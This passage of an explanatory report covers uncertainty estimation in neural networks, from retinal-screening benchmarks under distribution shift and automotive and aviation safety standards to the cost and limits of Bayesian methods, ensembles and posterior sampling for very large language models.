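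The second shift was also from American to Indian scans. For this shift, Band and colleagues reported the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased scan gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Method | US, no referral | India, no referral | India, half referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.4 | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 |
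| MC dropout | 91.4 | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| Ensemble of three | 90.3 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 |
| Ensemble of MC dropout networks | 92.5 | 94.1 | 86.8 | 62.3 |
| Variational inference | 83.3 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 |
| Ensemble of variational networks | 85.4 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

Without referral, every method had a higher AUC in India than in the United States. Nearly all of them met the standard that Britain's National Health Service recommends, detecting 85% of diseased eyes and clearing 80% of healthy ones, though only the MC dropout versions had met it on the American scans. From these figures, a hospital would have thought the system safe to use in another country.

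Referral then lowered the AUC for most methods. Among the 30% of Indian scans where the plain network was most confident, it could barely distinguish sick patients from healthy ones, and MC dropout and the ensemble were not much better. Their accuracy held up better (the ensemble's rose from 87.5% to 92.4% with half the scans referred), but confident errors remained among the scans no doctor would see.

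Ordinary variational inference did best on the Indian scans, although it had one of the lowest scores on American scans and had failed on severe cases. Band and colleagues had tuned every method on American data alone, as a developer would have to do before knowing where the system would be used. A developer choosing the best method on that data would have picked the ensemble of MC dropout networks, whose AUC fell to 62.3% on the Indian scans. Filos and colleagues had found the same kind of ensemble best on Indian scans, but that result did not carry over to the larger network Band and colleagues used, even though the data came from the same two countries.

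In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first device to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the images. It first checks the quality of the photographs and, if they are good enough, gives one of two results: see an eye specialist, or return for screening in 12 months. This simple check catches a blurred photograph but not a sharp photograph of something unfamiliar. The software may calculate an uncertainty internally, but it does not report one to the doctor.

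### Lists of answers with a guarantee

None of the referral thresholds came with a guarantee about errors. Conformal prediction provides one for any trained network, without a prior or posterior. For example, a clinic that sorts scans into healthy, mild and severe could use it to produce a list of possible grades that contains the right one at least 80% of the time.

1. The clinic takes nine scans with known grades that played no part in training.
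2. It gives each scan a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct grade. Suppose the scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
3. It multiplies 9 + 1 by 0.8, which gives 8, and takes the eighth score, 0.70, as the threshold. (If the product is not a whole number, it rounds up.)
4. For a new scan, it lists every grade whose score would be at most 0.70. These are the grades with a probability of at least 0.30.

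If the network gives a new scan probabilities of 0.85 for healthy, 0.10 for mild and 0.05 for severe, the list contains only "healthy". If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the list contains "healthy" and "mild", and the clinic can send the scan to a doctor.

If the new scan comes from the same population as the other nine, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the correct grade is on the list. This guarantee holds however bad the network is, though a bad network produces longer lists.

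The guarantee applies to the average over all patients, so a system can meet it and still do poorly on the sick. If 19.2% of patients have the disease, a system could reach 90% by listing the right answer for every healthy patient and for only 48% of the sick ones. A developer can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each grade, but needs enough examples of each grade.

The counting argument fails under distribution shift. Suppose a new camera makes the network less sure of the correct grades, so that 60% of the scores exceed 0.70. The lists then contain the right grade only 40% of the time, and the procedure doesn't detect this. The clinic would have to collect new scans with known grades and recalculate the threshold. Conformal prediction therefore competes with Bayesian networks on familiar data, where temperature scaling already worked well, but it doesn't provide the warning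 about unfamiliar inputs that motivated a distribution over weights.

### A stop sign in the fog

Road vehicle standards address safety at the level of the whole vehicle. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate for the situation, as in the 2016 Tesla crash. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists an annex of this standard on the implications for machine learning. UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles, calls for a structured safety argument from developers without prescribing a technology.

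In December 2024 ISO published a more specific document, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). It concentrates on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. The final draft has about three pages under a heading on deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty". In safety engineering, "uncertainty" can cover gaps in the data, the environment or the requirements, so the heading does not show that cars need a measure of epistemic uncertainty. By February 2026 ISO had marked the document for revision.

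*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how engineers might apply ISO/PAS 8800 by following the development of a network that detects stop signs, from the safety requirements to the final tests. The network must detect a sign correctly in 95% of the video frames in which one stands within 80 metres, place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, and avoid false detections in more than 99% of frames without a sign.

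The car's camera captures each sign in many frames, so the car can wait for several detections before it acts. But the same fog affects all the frames, so a network that never learned to recognise a sign in fog may miss it in every one. If errors in different frames were independent, a 5% miss rate would produce five misses in a row only about once in 3 million times. Epistemic uncertainty was meant to flag conditions that the network hadn't learned to handle.

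Hawkins defines six conditions and tests the network in them. Rain, fog and the angle of glare have four levels each, while ambient light, obstruction of the sign and damage to the sign have three each. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the developers need images for every one that can occur. They start from about 52,000 photographs of German roads, remove signs that Britain does not use and add artificial fog, glare and rain where examples are scarce. People who took no part in the development assemble the final test set, which includes extra images of conditions hard for human drivers. In this test, the chosen network meets its precision requirement up to a haze level of 0.5.

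While the car is driving, a separate step checks each image before it reaches the network. It can reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that come from a damaged sensor, and the vehicle can then switch to a safe state. The car also uses several sources of information in parallel. For example, its satellite position can help it estimate whether a stop sign is likely at that spot. These checks can detect known problems without measuring uncertainty about the network's weights. They are less help with unanticipated problems, such as a sticker that makes the network misread a clear, well-lit sign.

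The developers in the example train many different networks, keep those that meet the requirements, pick the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms, and discard the rest. They have therefore already done the training an ensemble needs, although running one would take more computing power in the car. The example shows that developers can build a safety argument under ISO/PAS 8800 around a single setting of the weights. Hawkins was illustrating the standard, not describing a product, so the example does not show whether Waymo or Wayve (co-founded by Alex Kendall) runs an ensemble.

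### Keeping an aircraft inside known conditions

Aviation guidance includes requirements closer to what Bayesian neural networks promised. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers systems that assist people or work with them. The minimum requirements that applicants should document include monitoring operating conditions and performance, and detecting inputs outside the distribution of the training data.

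The operating conditions are parameters with permitted ranges. For a camera, these might include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The range for one parameter may depend on another, so a developer could, for example, allow less blur at night than by day. The ranges can also be narrower than the conditions in which the aircraft flies, so that the network is used only where it performs well enough. Ordinary software can check sensor readings against these limits and disable the network when a reading falls outside them.

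This is easier for some systems than for others. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies EASA's approach to a collision-avoidance system that uses a neural network for compression, and defines operating conditions in more detail than earlier work on the same use case. For computer vision, EASA acknowledges that some parameters will need definitions based on meaning. For example, no sensor directly measures whether a runway has unusual markings. A photograph could meet every limit on brightness and blur and still contain something absent from the network's training data, so detecting unfamiliar inputs remains a separate requirement.

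An applicant could do that detection with a Bayesian neural network, an ensemble or a specialised detector like the one that had outperformed Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on house-number images.

*CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, has one section on unfamiliar inputs and another on estimating uncertainty and validating the estimates. It also examines runtime monitoring for a system that spots other aircraft by camera. So if aviation does not require weight posteriors, that is probably not because EASA overlooked the subject.

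EASA was still developing its rules in November 2025, when it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a general framework, which a second proposal planned for 2026 would apply to the different parts of aviation. The earlier guidance shows what the agency expected from applicants, but not whether approved aircraft carry such detectors.

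### Standards about uncertainty

Some standards bodies thought the existing documents were not specific enough. In its proposal for a new standard, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, the British standards body BSI lists nine published or planned AI standards, including ones on functional safety, robustness and risk management. It states that none of them treats uncertainty quantification in detail. The list leaves out ISO/PAS 8800 and EASA's guidance, so the statement doesn't cover every document that matters for cars and aircraft. In August 2024 ISO/IEC registered a project for a technical specification with the same scope.

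One of the nine, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, lists ensembles as a possible safety measure. It groups them with redundancy and diversity, next to supervision with constraints and mechanisms that detect a problem and switch to another system. Engineers have long used redundancy to guard against faulty parts. If two independent detectors each miss 5% of obstacles, both miss the same one 0.25% of the time. Five networks trained on the same photographs are far from independent, because the photographs may lack some kind of example that all five need. A radar fails for different reasons than a camera, so adding one may reduce shared errors more than adding another copy of the network, but the vehicle then needs a rule for when the radar and camera disagree.

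In March 2024, Germany's DIN published *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a specification devoted to the subject. It has sections on calibration, overconfidence and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, and it includes both methods that work with any model and methods that work only with a particular kind. Conformal prediction would belong in the first group, but it does not appear by name in any heading. Hawkins's stop-sign example does not use it either.

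One of DIN's two worked cases is a drone that combines uncertain readings from several sensors as it lands. The other, traffic sign recognition, uses an "uncertainty wrapper", which sits outside the network and uses other sources of information. A decision tree can sort images by factors such as rain or darkness, and the developer measures how often the network is wrong in each group. If the network misreads 60 of 1,000 test signs in heavy rain at night, the wrapper would give an uncertainty of at least 6% whenever the car's sensors detect those conditions. The network's own confidence does not affect this figure. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, asked in the title of a 2021 paper whether such estimates could relieve AI models of the responsibility for dependable uncertainty.

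An inspector can easily audit a wrapper by counting the errors in each group. But the wrapper gives the same uncertainty estimate for every sign in heavy rain at night, even one very unlike the training data. A posterior over the weights could in principle give that sign a higher uncertainty, though the developer would still have to show that its estimates were reliable, and the Indian eye scans illustrate how hard that is.

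### Prototypes and small computers

Research on machines that act on their own uncertainty continued. Toubeh and Tokekar (2019), in *Risk-Aware Planning by Confidence Estimation from Deep Learning-Based Perception*, considered a drone that photographs the ground so that a robot below can plan its route. A network labels each pixel, and every label has a cost, such as 1 for road, 5 for vegetation and 140 for a person. The planner adds a penalty for uncertainty:

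C(p) = L(p) + λ V(p)

L(p) is the penalty for the label at pixel p, V(p) measures how much the penalties vary across MC dropout passes, and λ sets how cautious the robot should be. Suppose the network labels a patch as road, but some passes label it a person and V is 40. With λ = 1, the patch's penalty rises from 1 to 41, and the planner may route the robot through vegetation instead. Toubeh and Tokekar found that accounting for uncertainty could make routes 18% less risky on average.

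This was a small version of the Bayesian car that McAllister and colleagues had proposed, with uncertainty passing from perception to a decision. It shows that a planner can use uncertainty estimates. But the planner was a classical search algorithm, and the researchers chose the label costs by hand. Nobody had to show that the robot would be safe in real traffic, or that it would still get anywhere if the network was uncertain about most of the scene.

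Filos's and Band's teams both introduced their benchmarks by pointing to successful applications of Bayesian deep learning in medicine and driving. Their sources for driving include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Kendall and Gal's vision experiments. These research papers don't show that a manufacturer had put such a system into service.

Computing demands were still an obstacle on the small processors in vehicles and devices. Toubeh and Tokekar found that dropout passes added little or no time if they fitted into one batch, but this requires hardware with spare capacity. In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) still describes repeated sampling as particularly challenging on embedded systems and tests two ways to avoid it.

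The first is a "probabilistic forward pass", which assumes that both the weights and the signals between layers follow bell curves. It then calculates means and variances directly instead of drawing samples. For an independent weight w and signal x with means μ and variances σ², the product has

mean = μ_w μ_x

variance = σ_w² σ_x² + σ_w² μ_x² + μ_w² σ_x²

If w has mean 2 and variance 0.25, and x has mean 3 and variance 1, the product has mean 6 and variance 6.5. The network sums these products and passes the result through each layer once. This was several orders of magnitude faster on embedded processors than a simple implementation of variational inference with sampling. But the method approximates variational inference, so it does not remove that method's weaknesses, such as the overconfidence between clusters of data that Foong and colleagues found.

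Klein's second approach shares one network among several final layers, which are trained to give different answers. Developers can add these layers to an existing network with little extra training, and the approach ran faster than any other uncertainty method in the comparison. This addresses much of the problem of limited computing power on small devices. A manufacturer would still need evidence that the layers disagree on dangerous inputs, and it is easier to test whether a camera check or a second sensor catches those inputs.

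## 2020 to 2026: what happens when networks become very large

Klein's fast approximations were meant for the small processors in vehicles and devices. The companies that train the largest language models have far more computing power, but their models also have far more weights. There was also a new question of whether averaging over networks still helps when a model has been trained on trillions of words.

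### A model with 100 billion weights

Consider a language model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common estimate of the computation is

C ≈ 6 × weights × tokens = 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations

Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight. Calculating how each weight should change takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of six. Generating text needs only the first two, or about 2 × 10^11 operations per token.

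| Approach | Training operations | Stored numbers | Operations per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 6 × 10^24 | 10^11 | 2 × 10^11 |
| Ensemble of five | 3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^11 | 10^12 |
| Independent bell curve per weight, 20 samples | 6 to 12 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Bell curve with all correlations, 20 samples | impractical | 10^22 | 4 × 10^12 |

The training range in the third row allows for steps that take up to twice as long, as they did in Bayes by Backprop. The last row is for a full covariance matrix, which records how every pair of weights varies together. Half of its entries duplicate the other half, but storing the rest at two bytes each would still fill 10 billion one-terabyte drives. Developers must therefore leave out nearly all the correlations, and Foong and colleagues had shown that this can make a network overconfident between clusters of data.

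Using twenty samples also takes twenty times as much computation for every answer. If users request 10 trillion tokens over the model's lifetime, a single network needs 2 × 10^24 operations and twenty samples need 4 × 10^25. The latter is more than it would take to train five networks.

Some companies could afford to train the ensemble of five in the table, which would need less than a third of 10^26 operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) records how well Anthropic's models predict text before later stages of training. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quotes a statement from the article that the company's frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, and often considerably less. A reply to the post points out that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more.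 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo takes 120,000 times the computation of ordinary training, so it would need about 7 × 10^29 operations.

With the 3 × 10^25 operations needed to train the ensemble, a developer could instead train one network with 2.2 times as many weights on 2.2 times as many tokens. Each answer would take 2.2 times the original computation, compared with five times for the ensemble. Abe and colleagues had found that a wider image network and an ensemble improved on largely the same images, so a developer who mainly wants better answers has good reason to build the larger model. Whether to build the ensemble then depends on whether the disagreement among its members is useful.

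### When every example is new

Developers might pay five times as much for a large gain in reliability, but *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (Aitchison, 2024) argues that Bayesian methods offer little gain in language-model training. Aitchison makes this argument despite having helped develop a Bayesian method for language models.

Suppose people who write "I'd like a cup of" continue with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A small dataset contains the phrase once, followed by "tea". A model that trains on that sentence repeatedly can keep reducing its training loss by moving the probability of "tea" towards 1, so it overfits by becoming overconfident. If the probability reaches 0.99, the model's average loss on new text is 2.0 bits, compared with 0.88 bits at the correct probability of 0.7.

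What the developer wants to minimise is the loss on new text,

L(w) = −E[log Q_w(y | x)]

where Q_w(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights w gives to the continuation y after the text x, and E averages over the real source of text. Nobody knows that source exactly. The Bayesian solution is to minimise the expected loss over all possible sources, weighted by their posterior probability, and the prediction that does so is the Bayesian model average. It gives "tea" a more cautious probability because one sentence is compatible with many sources.

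With enough text, the model can read each sentence only once, so every batch is a fresh sample from the real source. "Coffee" appears 30% of the time and brings the model's probability for "tea" back down. The gradient from each batch is then an unbiased estimate of the gradient of L(w), so ordinary training already reduces the loss on new text. Aitchison concludes that Bayesian averaging has the same objective but requires more computation, and that there is no good reason to expect it to reduce overfitting or improve calibration.

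*One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had made a similar case for training for only one epoch, or one pass through the dataset. Training for ten epochs is roughly like training for one epoch on ten copies of the data, which have a tenth of the diversity of a dataset that size without repeats. In a single epoch, the loss on recent batches also approximates the loss on new data, because the model has not trained on those batches before.

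The argument assumes that each example is independent of the current weights, that training takes small enough steps to settle near a minimum, that users supply text from the same source as the training data, and that the developer wants only good probabilities. Two of these assumptions may not hold even for a model trained on each example only once.

An unbiased gradient points in the right direction on average, but the model can take only as many steps as it has data. Ten trillion tokens may include just four sentences about a rare reaction between two drugs, and the proof doesn't guarantee that one pass over the data gives the probabilities a Bayesian would calculate from those four sentences. Aitchison acknowledges that the Bayesian objective averages over the uncertainty that remains when data are finite. This averaging could matter a great deal for rare facts, although it matters little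 for common phrases.

The loss also scores only the final probability. In the tumour example, networks that all output 0.5 and networks split between 0.99 and 0.01 would get the same loss. Aitchison's argument therefore weakens the case for averaging as a way to get better probabilities, but does not settle whether disagreement between networks carries extra information.

### Shift, repetition and fine-tuning

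The loss L(w) weights each input by how often it occurs in the source. An input that never occurs contributes nothing, so a model can minimise the loss and still behave arbitrarily on that input. Training on wide-ranging web text makes such inputs rarer, but a programmer may still ask about a library released after training ended. The single-epoch argument doesn't cover these cases, which were the main safety reason for wanting a posterior. Averaging over a posterior may not help with them either, since the most careful posterior samples of an image classifier had done no better than one ordinary network on distorted images.

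The argument also stops working in the second epoch because, as Aitchison explains, the examples now come from a stored list instead of the real source, and the current weights already depend on them. *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (2022) reports that models predicting whether a user will click on an advertisement suddenly overfit when the second epoch begins. It suggests that this involves the embedding layer, which turns categories into lists of numbers. After one epoch, these numbers may look quite different for examples the model has trained on than for new ones. The later layers then adapt quickly to the trained examples and do worse on new ones. Other kinds of model may deteriorate more gradually.

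Outside language-model training, models normally train on the same data many times. The ordinary image classifier in the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study made 500 passes through its data, and a hospital with 35,000 graded retinal photographs cannot collect enough new ones to avoid repetition. Aitchison accepts that Bayesian methods can still reduce overfitting when a model needs several passes. The argument can therefore help explain why language-model developers skip these methods in pre-training, the first stage of training, but not why developers of cars and medical devices do without them.

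Fine-tuning falls in between. A developer takes a pre-trained model and trains it further on a smaller dataset, perhaps a few thousand legal questions, often for several epochs. Researchers have used ensembles and Bayesian methods at this stage. Aitchison expects these methods to become less useful here too as datasets grow, although a specialised task may never have a large dataset.

### Disagreement that averages itself away

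Even a company that trained several very large networks might find that they hardly disagree. Kirsch (2024) calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, which begins with a case where the collapse follows from simple arithmetic.

Take the tumour networks again, half of which output 0.99 and half 0.01. Their disagreement is 0.92 bits. Now pair them at random and treat each pair's average as the output of a single model. A quarter of the pairs output 0.99, a quarter output 0.01, and the mixed half output 0.5. The disagreement between pairs is only 0.46 bits. The other 0.46 bits are inside the pairs, as the general rule says:

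total disagreement = disagreement between groups + disagreement within groups

With groups of twelve, the disagreement between groups falls to about 0.06 bits. The averaged prediction is still 0.5 and the total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but the calculation now attributes nearly all of that uncertainty to ambiguity in the scan. A doctor would conclude that more data could not help, even though the networks have learned nothing new about tumours.

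Kirsch also found this in experiments. On a curve with only four training points, the error bars of grouped ensembles narrowed as the groups grew, even far from the data. In another test, 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs also received pictures of house numbers. Regrouping the networks in steps, from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve, reduced their disagreement about the house numbers and gradually made that disagreement a less reliable way to tell these pictures from familiar ones. The drop in reliability was modest, but enough to cancel the advantage the best methods have over simple confidence scores.

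Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network acts internally something like an ensemble of ensembles, although nobody deliberately builds language models that way, because each layer adds up the signals from many units. If these units already represent many alternative explanations, the network's output has averaged them before anyone compares it with another network's output.

To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and widened their layers by factors of up to 64. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the networks disagreed less on both the digits and unfamiliar pictures of clothing. If disagreement falls on all inputs, an alarm with a fixed threshold will go off less often. But disagreement separated clothing from digits slightly better in the wider networks, so a developer who resets the threshold for each network could still use it in this case. Kirsch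 notes, though, that Fellaji and Pennerath had found that detection got much worse with width in similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

According to one theory, infinitely wide networks all learn the same function from any random start, under suitable conditions. Kirsch relates the collapse to this theory but calls the connection speculative. Bayes' rule does not in itself require a collapse. Foong and colleagues calculated the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network and found that it was still much less certain between two clusters of data than at the clusters. The shrinking disagreement in wide ensembles may therefore be another result of how developers train and compare networks, and need not mean that the data have settled the answer.

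If a wide network contains many predictors that disagree, it should be possible to recover them. Kirsch took one of the widest digit networks and learned ten masks, each of which switches off part of it. Training rewarded the masks for keeping the error low and for differing from one another. The ten sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks, but their combined uncertainty was worse at detecting images of clothing than the original network's softmax output. The disagreement is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because training rewarded it.

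For large image models, Kirsch used a simpler method that needed no extra training. Such a model usually divides a picture into regions and averages their features before it chooses a class. Skipping that average produces a separate prediction for each region, so one network yields up to 49 predictions, or 256 in one design. Several models were more accurate on the remaining images when Kirsch excluded those on which the regions disagreed most than when he excluded images using the original confidence score. However, the extracted ensembles had worse calibration error than the original networks, and temperature scaling helped them less. Kirsch describes the results as mixed but promising.

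### How quickly uncertainty falls

In the parked-car example, the variance of a Bayesian's estimate fell in proportion to 1/n after n sensor readings. A large network is more complicated, because many settings of its weights can produce the same outputs. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, measured how its uncertainty changes with the number of training examples, N, and fitted power laws:

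epistemic uncertainty ∝ N^γ

Cutting uncertainty to a tenth takes ten times as much data if the exponent γ is −1, but 10,000 times as much if γ is −0.25. The common objection that very large datasets make Bayesian methods unnecessary therefore depends on the value of γ.

Rosso and colleagues trained image classifiers on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of CIFAR-10, and repeated each experiment ten times with MC dropout. They also tested ensembles of five and ten networks, and sampling in which only the first one or two layers were random. The measured uncertainties followed power laws, with exponents that varied between set-ups, and did so on distorted images too. The researchers conclude that "so much data" is typically not enough to make epistemic uncertainty negligible.

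That conclusion is plausible, but the experiments cover a narrow range. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the largest subset was only four times the size of the smallest. A straight line through four points is weak evidence about a model trained on trillions of tokens. The theoretical link that Rosso and colleagues derive between uncertainty and error on new data applies to linear models, so for deep networks the power laws have been observed but not proven.

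Some of their other results suggest that the measurements depend as much on the method as on what the network has learned. When they combined MC dropout with a training procedure that seeks weights that still fit well after small changes, epistemic uncertainty rose as the dataset grew. In several experiments, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty fell with more data, although the images were no less ambiguous. The dropout rate also changed the exponents, which is a problem for a measure of how much the network has learned from the data.

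Measured uncertainty did not change consistently with model size either. In image networks with 11.7 million to 60.2 million weights, epistemic uncertainty rose with size under a variational method called IVON but changed little under MC dropout. In Vision Transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, uncertainty fell with size. Rosso and colleagues suggest that larger transformers learn smoother representations, so different dropout passes give similar answers. This resembles the collapse that Kirsch describes. Because uncertainty rose in some cases and fell in others, an engineer could not predict from a model's size alone whether its uncertainty signal would weaken.

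### Bell curves over fewer weights

The Laplace approximation avoids most of the extra training. A developer trains one network in the usual way, then measures how quickly the posterior probability falls as the weights move away from their trained values w*. The approximation is a bell curve centred on those values:

p(w | D) ≈ N(w*, H⁻¹)

H is the curvature of −log p(w | D) at w*. A single weight with a curvature of 100 has a variance of 1/100 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A weight that the data barely constrain might have a curvature of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. MacKay used this idea on small classifiers in 1992.

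The Laplace approximation is attractive because it works on a network someone else has already trained. But the Hessian matrix it uses, H, has as many entries as the full covariance matrix, 10^22 for a model with 100 billion weights, and describes only weights close to one solution. The approximation therefore leaves out networks with very different weights, which an ensemble might find.

Low-rank adapters make the matrix much smaller. In this kind of fine-tuning, the developer freezes each large weight matrix W and adds a product of two thin ones:

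W′ = W + BA

The Bayesian version places a Laplace approximation over A and B and leaves everything else fixed. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they have 65,536 weights. A full covariance matrix for A and B has 4.3 billion entries, which fits on an ordinary drive, while one for W would have 280 trillion.

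Rosso and colleagues applied this to Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, fine-tuning it on collections of questions. The reported uncertainty stayed flat however many examples they used. They think the model was already so saturated with pre-training data that a comparatively tiny dataset made no difference. A less reassuring possibility is that the method misses some uncertainty because it treats billions of frozen weights as known exactly. If the model never learned some fact in pre-training, much of the resulting uncertainty lies in those weights, and a bell curve over the adapter may not capture it.

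The same difficulty affects other methods that make only some layers random. Rosso and colleagues cite a proof that a network with a distribution over a suitable subset of its weights can represent any predictive distribution. Like the earlier proofs about depth, it does not show that training will find the right distribution over the weights. If the fixed early layers turn an unfamiliar picture into the same features as a familiar one, the last layer will make the same predictions for both, even if its weights are random. That may be why last-layer methods did so poorly on distorted images in the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues.

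IVON keeps a bell curve for every weight but makes it cheaper to learn. At each step it draws the weights from their current curves, calculates the gradient and updates a running estimate h of the curvature for each weight. It uses this estimate both to choose the size of the next step and to set the variance:

σ² = 1 / (N(h + δ))

N is the number of training examples and δ comes from the prior. With a million examples and h + δ equal to 0.01, the standard deviation of a weight is 0.01. Common training algorithms already store a running average like h, so the variance needs little extra memory. The weights' distributions are still independent, and users still have to run the network several times to estimate its uncertainty.

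Developers might adopt a Bayesian optimiser like this one for its speed rather than for safety. Aitchison points out that faster training is especially valuable when a model reads its data only once, because a slow algorithm may waste examples the model will not see again. Developers who wanted only the speed could keep the average weights and discard the variances.

Kim (2026), in *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, tries to repair a different weakness, the tendency of ordinary variational inference to miss all but one peak of the posterior. Instead of minimising the KL divergence, Kim's method matches the score, the gradient of the log probability with respect to the weights. The term p(D) does not depend on the weights, so it disappears from the gradient. If q_t is the current approximation, the next one minimises the average of

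α ‖∇log q(w) − ∇log q_t(w)‖² + ‖∇log q(w) − ∇log p(w | D)‖²

over weights drawn from q_t. The second term pulls q towards the posterior, and the first prevents it from changing too abruptly. Suppose the true posterior for one weight is a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1. At w = 2.1 its score is −10. An approximation with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a score of −2.5 there, so the method narrows it.

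The method can use small batches of data, which let Kim apply it to Vision Transformers. The proof that it converges requires the chosen family of distributions to be rich enough. This condition holds if the true posterior is a bell curve, but it usually fails for a neural network. The experiments compare the method with three other variational methods, so a developer choosing between it and an ensemble would need a different test.

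### Sampling for the price of training

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should largely stop refining such approximations and sample from the posterior instead. They say sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as long as training. According to several recent studies, it now takes about as long as training once each chain has a good starting point.

The main change is in how the sampler starts. Older methods ran one chain for a long time to find plausible networks. The newer approach trains several networks in the ordinary way, as for a deep ensemble, then starts a separate chain from each. The chains can run in parallel, each exploring the region around its starting point. Many of the samplers also skip the test that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses to accept or reject each new setting of the weights, because in a large network it can reject nearly every proposal.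 Skipping the test introduces a small error, but Sommer and Rügamer consider a bad starting point or too few samples a bigger problem.

In one of their examples, a network with three hidden layers of 16 units learned a small regression task about aerofoils. A single chain with 1,000 samples predicted as well as an ensemble of 35 networks and took less time. They also collected other studies' results on larger networks, shown here with the number of weights the sampler varied.

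| Network | Sampled weights | Measure | Comparison method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Accuracy | 0.90 (ensemble) | 0.91 |
| Vision Transformer, Imagenette photographs | 22 million | Log-likelihood | −0.99 (ensemble) | −0.77 |
| Wide image network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Calibration error | 0.014 (averaged weights) | 0.005 |
| Llama 3 language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Detection of unfamiliar text | 0.80 (ordinary training) | 0.95 |

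The last row is the most relevant to safety. With sampling, the model assigned higher uncertainty to unfamiliar text than to familiar text 95% of the time, compared with 80% with ordinary training, even though the sampler varied less than 3% of the weights. This large improvement is evidence against the view that a partial method cannot detect anything new. However, the loss on English text was also higher with sampling, 4.40 compared with 4.20, so the developer would have to accept somewhat worse predictions.

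The results on images are encouraging but limited. Sommer and Rügamer chose them as examples to support a position, and the table measures performance only on familiar images. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had also done well on familiar images, but standard priors made it fail on distorted ones. Sommer and Rügamer defend these priors as reasonable because recent networks perform well with them. But sampling the same posterior faster does not correct the prior, and if a sampler avoided the failure by staying close to its starting point, it would succeed because it had not fully explored the posterior.

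The 100-billion-weight model also has about 460 times as many weights as the sampler varied in Llama 3, and nobody in these studies has tried sampling at that size. If sampling there really took as long as training, one chain would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and five chains would need 6 × 10^25, still below the 10^26 in Anthropic's statement. Sommer and Rügamer also concede that no one can guarantee, with a realistic budget, that a sampler has reached the true posterior of a large network.

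Sommer and Rügamer regard using the samples as the main remaining obstacle. A network with 1,000 posterior samples must process each input 1,000 times, and they estimate that recent Bayesian networks can need up to 1,000 times the computing resources of an ordinary one to run, even with parallel processing. At two bytes per weight, 1,000 copies of a 100-billion-weight model would take up 200 terabytes. They propose saving all the samples and then distilling them into a smaller set that gives nearly the same predictions, which they present as a direction for research. This raises a safety concern because a smaller set that preserves the average prediction on familiar inputs may lose the rare disagreements between samples that would have revealed an unfamiliar input.

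Sommer and Rügamer are more cautious about the largest language models. They expect any organisation that can train a model of GPT-5's size to be able to store several copies, but say the benefits for open-ended writing are still unclear, since a model may correctly assign probability to many different next sentences. They see a stronger case when a language model chooses among fixed answers, as in medical triage, and suggest sampling only an adapter or another small part of the network. A thousand samples of an adapter with 200 million weights would take up 400 gigabytes instead of 200 terabytes. Each sample would still need a separate pass through every layer from the first adapted one onwards, so the saving in running time depends on how late in the network the adapter begins.

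## 2022 to 2024: why researchers and developers put their effort elsewhere

By the time sampling from large networks became practical, several researchers who had trained in Bayesian methods for the sake of safety had moved to other work. Some explained why in public, and those who stayed published their own account of what had gone wrong.

### A doctoral student changes his mind

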